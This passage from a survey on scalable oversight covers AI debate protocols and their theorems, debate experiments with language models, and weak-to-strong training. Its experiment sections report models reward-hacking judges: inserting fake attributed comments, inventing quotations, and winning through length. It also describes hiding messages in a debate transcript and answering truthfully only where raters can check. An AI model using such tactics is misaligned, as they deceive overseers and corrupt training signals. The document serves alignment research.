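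The PSPACE theorem holds for debaters with unlimited computing power, which could factor the number, but its guarantee doesn't extend to debaters that anyone could build.

### Writing the whole argument out

One solution is to forbid unexplained claims. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, Alice has to write out her complete argument, down to steps that a person could judge. Bob can check each step, so he can find any error. In the prime-number example, Alice can no longer claim that a range contains no factor without writing out every division, a task she could never finish. She can still write out the Miller–Rabin test, which is short.

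"Doubly efficient" means that the protocol limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. The side with the right answer gets a higher expected reward even if its work is limited to roughly the number of steps in the argument. This is a reason to expect that training a model against itself will favour correct answers. The judge needs only one human judgement if human judgements are consistent.

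The debaters have to work out the full argument, which has about $q^d$ steps if each claim rests on $q$ smaller ones and this continues for $d$ levels. With ten subclaims per claim and six levels, that is a million steps. For the change to the program, Alice would have to explain how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so another version of the protocol treats each judgement as partly random. Alice states the probability that a person would say yes at each step, and Bob can challenge one of these estimates. The judge then collects many human answers to the challenged question. The number of answers needed doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it isn't small. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the protocol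 with constants that require about 20 million answers, even for a computation whose result shifts no more than the judgements it uses. Researchers rarely try to minimise the constants in such proofs, so the real requirement may be far lower.

### Betting on where the error might be

A code reviewer can often tell where a bug is likely without being able to find it. Prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues developed to deal with obfuscated arguments, relies on this ability. Bob, the estimator, now only has to give sensible probabilities instead of finding the flaw.

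Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her claim into $q$ subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each combination of true and false subclaims, which also determines a probability for each subclaim on its own. Alice then picks a subclaim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim the same way. After $d$ levels, a human judges the last small claim directly.

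Alice gets a small reward at the start if her answer agrees with a random draw from Bob's opening estimate. After that, her reward depends on how well Bob's numbers fit together. With $k$ levels left, it is

$$\rho^{-k}\, a\,(v - \hat p).$$

Here $\hat p$ is the probability that Bob gave the current claim in the previous round. Alice sets $a$ to 1 if she thinks $\hat p$ is too low, −1 if she thinks it is too high, and 0 if she thinks it is about right. The value $v$ is 1 if the claim follows from a random draw of subanswers using Bob's new probabilities, and 0 otherwise. At the last level, $v$ is the human's verdict. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The number $\rho$ measures how stable the argument is and makes the stakes rise from level to level.

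In the prime-number example, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it. He therefore gives each claim that a range has no factor a probability of 90%. Alice can pick a range and say that 90% is too low. If someone could check that range immediately, she would gain 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and lose 0.9 in the tenth, for an average of zero. She knows no more than Bob about where the factor is, so she can't beat his estimates, and the obfuscated argument doesn't help her.

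### What the theorem guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one guarantee for honest provers and another against dishonest ones. For completeness, suppose that Alice can answer every subquestion in her argument and that the argument is stable. Then she earns at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$ on average, whatever Bob does. For soundness, Bob has a strategy that holds her average reward to at most

$$\frac{P(\text{Alice is right})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta,$$

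where $\eta$ is a margin of error that Bob can shrink by doing more work. A prover who is always wrong earns at most $\eta$, so training should favour right answers if $\eta$ is small enough. The soundness guarantee doesn't depend on stability, and it holds even if Alice's subclaims are too hard for either debater.

The proof constructs Bob's estimates by repeated correction. He starts by treating every combination of subanswers as equally likely. Whenever Alice can tell his estimates from the truth, the construction adjusts them to remove her advantage. Each correction makes measurable progress, so only a limited number can occur. Nobody could run this procedure, because each correction uses the true answers. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob of limited size exists, and training would have to find him.

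Stability is the most important condition in practice. An argument is $\rho$-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$ whenever each subanswer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This bound must hold even if the errors are arranged in the most damaging way.

For example, suppose a conclusion about a drug holds only if most published studies support it, and 60 out of 90 do. Overturning the conclusion takes errors in 15 of the 60. If those 15 are chosen at random, each of the 60 is wrong with probability 1/4 and the conclusion is always wrong, so $\rho$ is 4. An argument that needs all of its 100 subclaims is much less stable, with $\rho$ equal to 100.

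Without stability, a dishonest Bob could spread a large error so thinly that Alice couldn't expose it. Suppose a true claim depends on all 100 of its subclaims being true, and Bob gives the claim only a 20% chance. He can give every subclaim a probability of 99.2% and say that in 80% of cases exactly one of them fails. Whichever subclaim Alice attacks, she can show only that he was wrong by 0.8 percentage points. With stability and $\rho = 4$, an error of 80 points in the claim would mean an error of at least 20 points in some subclaim. Because the stakes rise, Alice's eventual gain would then outweigh any earlier losses.

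The first version of the paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version instead uses the probability of each subclaim on its own and proves the corrected theorem.

If a correct argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from a false one, and they think people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements all being exactly right. This is reasonable for a review of drug trials, but a mathematical proof can fail because of a single bad step, and so can an accelerator with a thousand essential parts. For mathematics, they suggest using proofs that a computer can check and reserving debate for less exact claims.

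The theorem about training needs stronger conditions than these. To guarantee that Alice is right more than 95% of the time, with $\rho = 2$ and six levels, it assumes that her arguments are unstable on at most 1 question in 12,800. It sets the same limit on questions with any subquestion she can't answer. The guarantee is an average over questions, so it doesn't ensure that she is right on any particular one. The theorem also assumes that Bob gives a nearly best response to whatever Alice has learned, so developers would have to update him several times for each update to her.

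### What the guarantee costs

In one debate, the number of times the protocol has to run a model of Alice's kind is at most proportional to

$$\frac{q \cdot 2^{3q} \cdot n \cdot d^3}{\eta^2},$$

where $n$ is the length of the question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that this improves on writing out the full argument when $\rho$ is much smaller than $q$.

A useful value of $\eta$ leads to a stricter condition that isn't in the paper. Alice's reward for honesty may be only $\rho^{-(d+1)}$, so $\eta$ has to be smaller than that, or a liar might earn just as much. The bound on the work required depends on $1/\eta^2$, so it grows roughly as $\rho^{2d}$. Checking the full argument takes $q^d$ steps, so as arguments get deeper, the bound can fall below that only if $\rho^2$ is well below $q$. With ten subclaims, $\rho$ has to be about 3 or less.

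A larger $q$ makes this condition easier to meet, but it also increases the factor $2^{3q}$, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The factor grows exponentially because Bob has to give a probability for every combination of answers. For example, with $q = 10$, $\rho = 2$, a 1,000-bit question and an $\eta$ of 1% of the honest reward, the bound for six levels is about $4 \times 10^{23}$ model calls, ignoring the unknown constant in the formula. The full argument has a million steps. The bound is smaller than the number of steps in the full argument only from 58 levels, where the full argument would have $10^{58}$ steps.

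This is an upper limit on the computation a suitable Bob requires. A trained neural network might give good probabilities with a tiny fraction of that computation, but whether it does is an empirical question. The theorem itself gives no reason to expect a saving in computation at realistic sizes.

Prover–estimator debate looks better on the number of debates needed for training. If Bob picks subclaims at random, a developer has to run about $q^d$ debates before Bob catches an error. With prover–estimator debate, a useful signal appears after about $\rho^d$ debates. For the same six-level argument, that means 64 debates instead of a million.

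### Random checks weighted by importance

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the protocol by removing Bob's probabilities. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and answers each one. Bob works out how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If it is too sensitive, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random, giving more weight to those that matter more, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human judges the last claim.

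Bob can choose subclaims at random, without knowing where the error is or even whether there is one. In the drug example, if the conclusion is false, at least 15 of the 60 studies that Alice cites don't really support it, so a random choice finds one of them at least a quarter of the time. In general, he picks a false subclaim with probability at least $1/\rho$ at each level, so over $d$ levels he exposes a false claim with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho = 2$ and six levels, this is 1 in 64, and 191 debates catch the error with 95% probability. Random checks on the conference schedule were inefficient because a single conflict was enough to spoil it, but in this protocol Alice would lose for making an argument that a single error could spoil.

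The table compares how these resource requirements grow for ten subclaims and six levels. It omits the large extra factors in the prover–estimator bound and the smaller factors from repeating Li and colleagues' protocol.

| Stability $\rho$ | Prover–estimator bound, $\rho^{2d}$ | Li and colleagues' protocol, $\rho^d$ | Full argument, $q^d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,096 | 64 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 531,441 | 729 | 1,000,000 |
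| 4 | 16,777,216 | 4,096 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 (every subclaim is essential) | $10^{12}$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The guarantees are also stronger than those of prover–estimator debate. They hold for each question, not just on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. Training should be more stable because Bob's best strategy no longer depends on Alice's.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning that one can ask a person questions but can't inspect how they reach their answers. For an argument whose sensitivity is at least $\rho$ at every level, Bob and the judge together need on the order of $\rho^d$ judgements. To be right 95% of the time in the six-level example, they need at least 58. This is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge asks only once, because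 the limit also counts the questions Bob asks to work out what a person would say about every step.

Other results in complexity theory get around such limits by using the internal structure of what they query. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement, because it would be like reading the code that implements that judgement. Chen and colleagues do without an opposing debater under a robustness condition, but this condition is a special case of low sensitivity, so it doesn't help with arguments in which every part is essential.

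### Whether debaters learn to be honest

A winning strategy for the honest side is useful only if training can find it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, argue that earlier work largely ignored this. They also think an AI's main advantage over people is more likely to come from facts about the world that only it has learned than from raw computing power, in which case learning should be central to the theory.

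In this model, a new question arrives in each round. Alice proposes an answer, the two sides debate it, and both see the judge's verdict. They don't know in advance how the judge decides, and they never see the true answer. The measure of success is how often Alice's answer is wrong.

Bob is usually scored on the number of debates he loses in the worst case. This works poorly because Alice might make an unbeatable argument every time, so every strategy has the same worst case and Bob can get away with never raising a real objection. In one constructed example, this leaves a one in four chance that Alice starts with a wrong answer and keeps it for ever. If Bob's score leaves out the debates that nobody could have won, the expected number of mistakes in the same example falls to at most 1.5, however many rounds there are.

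Even with the better score, competing debaters can do worse than cooperating ones. In another constructed case, opposed debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds, while debaters who work together make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest that developers explore training with cooperating debaters. But their cooperating debaters share the aim of giving right answers, which alignment training is supposed to produce. No reward in the model could teach that aim directly, because nobody reveals the true answers.

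A judge who is 99% accurate may train a system that is much less accurate. Let $d$ now stand for the number of mistakes that the best learner makes when the judge is always right. In some cases, $k$ wrong verdicts force every learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to $k \times d$. If $d$ is 10 and the judge errs in 1% of debates, Alice could be wrong on 10% of questions, up to a constant factor. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, by contrast, the learner's error rate can approach the rate of wrong labels. Lechner and colleagues built these cases to be difficult, so wrong verdicts may do less damage in real debates.

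### True evidence that steers the judge

A debate can reach the right verdict and still influence the judge in ways nobody asked for. Holland and colleagues imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, so an honest debater should win. But the debater could choose evidence that, although entirely true, also suggests the owner neglected maintenance, which the judge was never asked to decide.

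They study this in the version of doubly-efficient debate with random judgements, where Alice reports a probability at each step. Bob challenges a report only if it looks clearly wrong, so Alice can shift each one slightly up or down to convey a hidden message. If the shift $\Delta$ is small enough, she wins about as often as an honest debater would. Over $T$ steps, the transcript's information about the message grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$, until the transcript reveals most of the message. With the constants above, $\Delta$ can be about 0.0004, so a few million steps would be enough to convey most of the message, up to a constant factor.

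Their remedy lets Bob challenge a persistent drift over many steps as well as a single bad estimate. A window of 256 steps is enough to catch a shift of that size. Under this rule, an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, and a debater who uses the shift wins less than 1% of the time. The judge must do more work to check a longer window, and the rule stops only this way of hiding a message.

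The result measures how much information a reader could extract from the transcript, not how much the transcript would change a person's beliefs. This difference matters most when the same judge will later make other decisions. An AI system could win many debates honestly and use them to make people more willing to trust it with something else.

### What each protocol gives up

All of these protocols nearly meet the strict version of opacity-tolerance. The judge never looks inside either debater and needs to understand only one small claim from a long argument. In the protocols that split claims into smaller ones, people also have to agree on how the subclaims support the conclusion. The protocols differ in how far they scale and how much human effort and computing they need.

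| Protocol | When it scales | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate | The honest debater can find every flaw, which obfuscated arguments prevent | One short debate and one verdict |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The debaters can write the whole argument out | About $q^d$ steps for the debaters, but few human judgements if people answer consistently |
| Prover–estimator debate | The argument is stable, and Bob gives a nearly best response to Alice | One human judgement per debate, but a very large proven bound on computing |
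| Li and colleagues' protocol | The argument is stable | Somewhat more than $\rho^d$ debates, each with a human judgement |

None of the guarantees refers to a fixed level of capability. The theorems for limited debaters compare Alice's capability with Bob's, so they can apply to stronger models as long as both debaters improve together and the judge remains reliable on small claims.

The requirement to be cheap is harder for debate to meet. Developers could hold debates on only a sample of training questions, but the loss in performance would remain, because an honest prover has to be able to answer every subquestion and support its claim with an argument that the rules accept. A model that couldn't justify a correct claim, such as the prediction drawn from passenger records, would lose the debate.

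## Debate experiments with language models

The theorems assume that debaters play well and that the judge is reliable about small claims. Researchers test whether language models behave this way by having strong models debate questions with known answers, such as programming problems, with a weaker model or a person as the judge. They hide the correct answer from the judge and count how often the verdict is right.

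Debate experiments can test three things. The first is whether debate helps a judge reach the right verdict about an answer. The second is whether training on those verdicts improves the model, since it may also teach the model to win debates without giving better answers. The third is whether a benefit found at today's capability gap between debaters and judge would last if the debaters improved and the judge didn't.

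The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer unopposed. In many experiments the researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Judges are then less accurate than after a debate, and Zhang and colleagues note that many human errors come from consultants who obscure the relevant evidence. Consultancy of this kind is a weak baseline, because a judge who always believes the consultant will be correct only half the time. Open consultancy is fairer, since the model defends its own answer. Another important comparison is with a judge who reads the answer without any argument.

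### Hidden and visible evidence

The early successes came from reading-comprehension questions where the debaters could see a story and the judge couldn't. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that both human and AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

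Part of this benefit comes from finding evidence, since a debater can quote a sentence the judge has never seen that settles the question. This helps less when the judge already has the text. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, code and logic. Debate still beat consultancy, but it was not significantly better than having the judge answer without the hidden article or a debate.

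The accelerator is mostly a problem of visible evidence, since people can read the physics argument but can't follow it.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests visible evidence directly. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A critic reads the solution and says whether it agrees. The two then exchange arguments, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. Neither model has to defend an assigned position. The baseline is open consultancy, which uses the same proposer but no critic.

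The experiments used 976 programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The judges' score was macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct answers and identifying wrong ones. Accuracy can make a judge that accepts every answer look better than it is. If 60.8% of the answers are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

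The solve rates in the table are for each model working alone. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did its own checking.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solve rates | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checks: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
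| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67%, 53% |

Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers they rejected stayed about the same. The drop matters for training because the model gets a reward for every wrong answer that a judge accepts.

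Two conditions separated the successes from the failures. First, the critic had to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge was when reading only the answer. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic had almost no such advantage. Second, the judge had to check what the critic said. The judges in those two pairings mostly summarised the critic's opinion and did less checking of their own than they did without a critic.

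Every debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, including those in the two pairings that failed, so this advantage wasn't enough on its own. Amplification and recursive critique both rely on it, but it helps a judge only if the critic knows something the judge doesn't.

Elasky and colleagues treat the two conditions as a hypothesis, because they tested only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two. ARC-AGI-2 is also much harder than the programming problems, so it is hard to separate the critic's advantage from general ability. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. A simpler prompt reduced it from 14.0 to 7.3 points for the largest Qwen pairing.

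In a June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues are more sceptical about the judge's contribution. On the programming problems, the larger Qwen judge's recall (the rate at which it classifies answers correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because critics tend to be wrong on hard problems. But they now think that much of the judging is probably rubber-stamping. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores were within three points of the critics'.

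If the judge mostly repeats the critic's opinion, a developer could skip the judge and ask the critic directly. A separate judge is useful mainly when the critic might be dishonest, and nobody in these experiments gave the critic a reason to be. One commenter on the update objected that the setup was a grader with extra scaffolding rather than an adversarial debate. If the judge adds little to the critic's opinion, opacity-tolerance would require people to trust the critic.

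### One critique instead of a debate

Dropping the rebuttals made no measurable difference in the three successful pairings. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate in 94–99% of cases. One model can therefore answer, another criticise the answer once, and a third decide, which takes less computing than a full debate. On the programming problems, adding a second consultant to match the computing used in debate didn't close the gap to debate.

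The update added three pairings on mathematics, which show why the choice of baseline matters. All figures are macro-F1.

| Debater and judge | Task | Full debate | Answer and one critique | Consultancy | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.766 | 0.719 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.615 | 0.621 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.692 | 0.661 |
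| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Mathematics | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

On mathematics, debate beats consultancy in the gpt-oss pairing, but the judge does equally well by just reading the answer. Debate looks good there because the consultant's arguments mislead the judge. For the largest Qwen pairing on mathematics, debate's gain over the answer alone is a third of its gain over consultancy. Debate still beats the answer alone by 0.15 to 0.19 on ARC-AGI-2 and, for the same Qwen pairing, on code.

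A single critique costs about as much as having another model read the answer and comment on it, which developers could easily afford if they need verdicts on only a sample of cases. But all of the problems in these experiments have answers that a program or an answer key can check. The judge and critic also always came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots. Before using the method, a developer should measure whether the critic beats the judge, as Elasky and colleagues recommend, and this measurement requires problems with known answers.

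### Human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that people gain more from debate than weak AI judges do. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Participants chose the statement they believed, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

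Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The debate group's improvement is statistically significant. The comparison between the groups is weaker evidence, because the debate group started ten points lower and finished only nine points higher. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and a nine-point difference between groups of that size could easily be due to chance.

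A signal that is right 58% of the time is a poor basis for training, so Carro and colleagues tried to improve it. When they combined several people's answers and gave confident people more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Letting the judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but keeping only those meant discarding more than 70% of the data. Both improvements require more human hours.

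Results were mixed for AI judges that weren't instructed to hold particular beliefs. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. All three small open models got worse, one falling from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these judges started far above the human participants, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse. Still, a developer who replaces people with a cheap AI judge can't assume that debate will help the judge.

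### Training models by debate

A model that hasn't been trained to debate has no special skill at exploiting the judge, but training could give it one. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on questions about texts hidden from the judge and found that the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to be convincing brought no such improvement. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on these experiments, describes a flaw in earlier work, in which an AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, making consultancy look worse than it should. The 2024 study addressed this by using a calibrated judge, and debate still did better than consultancy.

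For alignment, the trained model's own answers matter more than the judge's verdicts. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) evaluated those answers at Google DeepMind. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class was trained on hard mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge.

In the baseline, the model (Alice) writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether its final answer is correct. Alice's reward $r$ is the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, a copy of the same model (Bob) writes a critique before the judge votes, and Bob's reward is $1 - r$. Both roles train the same network. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results and to train a comparison model directly on them.

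The baseline model soon learned to exploit the judge. It inserted comments falsely attributed to the judge or Bob, and nearly all of its solutions contained such comments by 60% of the way through training. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, which is known as reward hacking.

With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy held near its peak. The peak itself was only slightly higher.

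| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge and debate | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on correct answers. Its stable accuracy is more valuable than the two extra points, because on tasks without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy starts to fall and so don't know when to stop training.

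In early runs without a word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They limited critiques to 50 to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. The experiment didn't test an obfuscated argument, which would be hard to expose in 150 words.

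Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment in which the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms, yet the solver's accuracy still increased. Even a critic that argues unfairly can apparently push a solver towards correct answers. This is good news if people only want the answers, but it is less reassuring about honesty. In their setup the same network learns both roles, so a developer who releases the solver also releases the network that was trained as the critic.

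Training by debate takes more compute than training with a judge alone. Only half of each batch trained Alice, and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two players stable, so Alice needed more steps to reach her best accuracy. But as with amplification, the finished model takes no more compute to run. People have to trust the AI judge and don't need to follow the mathematics themselves.

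### Whether the critic has to learn too

Debate training would be simpler and cheaper if a fixed critic worked as well as one that trains alongside the solver. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment investigated whether it does, without training anything. It had a model write many solutions and many critiques of each, then selected the solutions the judge rated highest and the critiques that lowered the judge's ratings most. This imitates the pressure of training, which also favours whatever the judge rewards.

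On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic fixed this. Selecting the strongest critiques did not clearly improve results further, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on two kinds of task but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, partly because each question required 52,500 calls to the debating model and cost about $500.

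Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary training runs, where a fixed critic did no better than no critic. The two results may be compatible, because selection can only choose among solutions the model already writes, while training can produce new tricks that a fixed critic has never encountered. If that is the explanation, the critic has to keep learning, and a fixed critic will work only when training pressure is mild.

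Rebuttals may likewise be more useful when the critic has been trained, because a trained critic may bluff and the solver can use a reply to point that out. An untrained critic is mostly sincere, so its opening statement already contains what the judge needs.

### When the judge falls further behind

Kenton and colleagues widened the capability gap by weakening the judge. They turned off its private reasoning and limited it to fewer than fifty words, so it could rarely solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the model quickly learned to exploit the judge. One critique helped, and letting Alice reply to Bob helped more. With the reply, her accuracy almost reached the level achieved with the normal judge and a single critique. A developer can therefore make up for some weakness in the judge by spending more compute on a longer debate.

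In debates before the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice replied in bold type and capital letters. The judge's verdicts got steadily worse during training, at about the same rate as the normal judge's did with one critique, so the extra round slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

The size of the gap between judge and debater may matter less than whether the judge has some minimum skill. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, debate helped Gemini 3 Flash, whose solve rate on puzzles was 50 percentage points lower than its debater's. It didn't help gpt-oss-20B on code, where the gap was only 9 points. Gemini 3 Flash could rarely find a puzzle's rule, but it could usually check a specific objection, such as that a proposed rule fails on one of the example grids.

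Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, offers some support for this from training without debate. Wang trained two small models on grade-school mathematics with various AI judges. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge ended up accepting 99% of the smaller model's wrong answers, while a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family accepted 47%. In two planned comparisons, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled sooner, which is hard to explain if only the gap matters. But the study covered only 12 combinations of model and judge, too few to separate the two explanations, and all but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they scored.

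AI judges would meet a minimum level of skill more easily than people would, because developers can replace an AI judge with a better one, while people's abilities stay the same as debaters get more persuasive. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that arguing for the truth gave AI persuaders a smaller advantage than it gave human ones, and suggests that the advantage may shrink further as AI systems become more persuasive. The study didn't test debate, where an opponent can answer a persuasive falsehood, but an opponent helps only if the judge can tell which debater is right on the disputed point.

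## Weak-to-strong training

Amplification and debate are meant to improve the overseer, whereas weak-to-strong training uses an overseer that is often wrong. A developer trains a strong model (the student) on labels from a weaker overseer (the supervisor), hoping that the student learns the intended task and not the supervisor's mistakes.

Weak-to-strong training could work because a pretrained model may already know how to do the task. A language model that can write complicated code probably also represents internally whether a program does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which of its knowledge the developer wants it to use, rather than teach it about programming, and labels with some errors may be good enough for that. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) introduced the term in its title for cases where the student ends up better than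 its supervisor.

### Measuring what the student recovers

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, used small models as stand-ins for people. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task and then had it label new examples. They trained a large model on those weak labels, and another copy of the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

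$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor.

In this example, a student with a PGR of 1 would still be wrong on one question in five. PGR is also an average, so a student could recover most of the gap and still copy its supervisor on the few questions that matter most.

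### The first results

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The tasks were 22 language benchmarks, chess puzzles, and reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer.

| Task | Gap recovered by simply training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student | What helped |
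|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Recovery rises | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Recovery falls | A chain of models of increasing size, each labelling data for the next |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Recovery stays low | Extra training to predict the text of the conversations, which added roughly 10 to 20 points |

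Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it departs from the supervisor's label. Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, a term that rewards the student's confident predictions even where they contradict the label. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It did slightly worse than ordinary training when the gap between supervisor and student was small, and no method worked on every task.

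Reward modelling is the closest of these tasks to alignment, so its 10% is the most worrying result. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

### Why the method looks cheap

The supervisor labels examples once, the developer trains the student in the usual way, and the finished model needs no extra computing. Nobody has to split up questions, run debates or interpret the student's internals, and the supervisor doesn't have to follow the student's reasons. The method looks better than anything else a developer could try in terms of cost and how little it depends on human understanding.

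The main drawback is lost performance, since a student at 72% is eight points below what the same model could reach with correct labels. But as with amplification, a rival may not have correct labels either and would then have to train on something easier to measure.

Easy-to-hard generalisation means training only on easier problems that people can judge. It costs about the same as weak-to-strong training, but leaves the harder problems unlabelled instead of risking wrong labels. For the accelerator, physicists might label thousands of textbook problems but no novel designs.

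### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

The student is trained to match every label, including the wrong ones. If it fit unlimited weak labels perfectly, it would copy its supervisor and recover none of the performance gap. Developers stop training long before that, but Burns and colleagues already saw the problem begin. In reward modelling, when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before training had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best moment, which a developer needs correct labels to find, would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the performance gap there and 15 more on the language benchmarks.

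Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, an encouraging trend that may not hold when the supervisors are people. Pretraining gives language models a lot of practice at predicting what people write but little at predicting the mistakes of small language models. A superhuman model would probably find it easy to predict which answer a human rater would pick, and could learn to give that answer.

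The model could also answer truthfully on only some questions. Suppose raters are reliable on school physics and often wrong about accelerators. A model that gives true answers about school physics and the answers raters expect about accelerators will fit their labels better than one that always answers truthfully. It only has to distinguish the questions people can check from those they can't. Tests on school physics wouldn't reveal the problem. Easy-to-hard training removes the reward for this behaviour, since nobody labels the accelerator questions, but it doesn't rule the behaviour out.

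The experiments also relied on correct answers that would not be available in real use. Burns and colleagues used them to train the supervisors, measure recovery and compare methods, though they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language benchmarks out of that comparison. Pretraining may also have helped, because questions similar to the benchmark questions probably appear online with good human answers. No such text exists for judgements beyond human ability. In a separate test, an image model pretrained without labels still did much better than its weak supervisor, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on having seen answers in pretraining.

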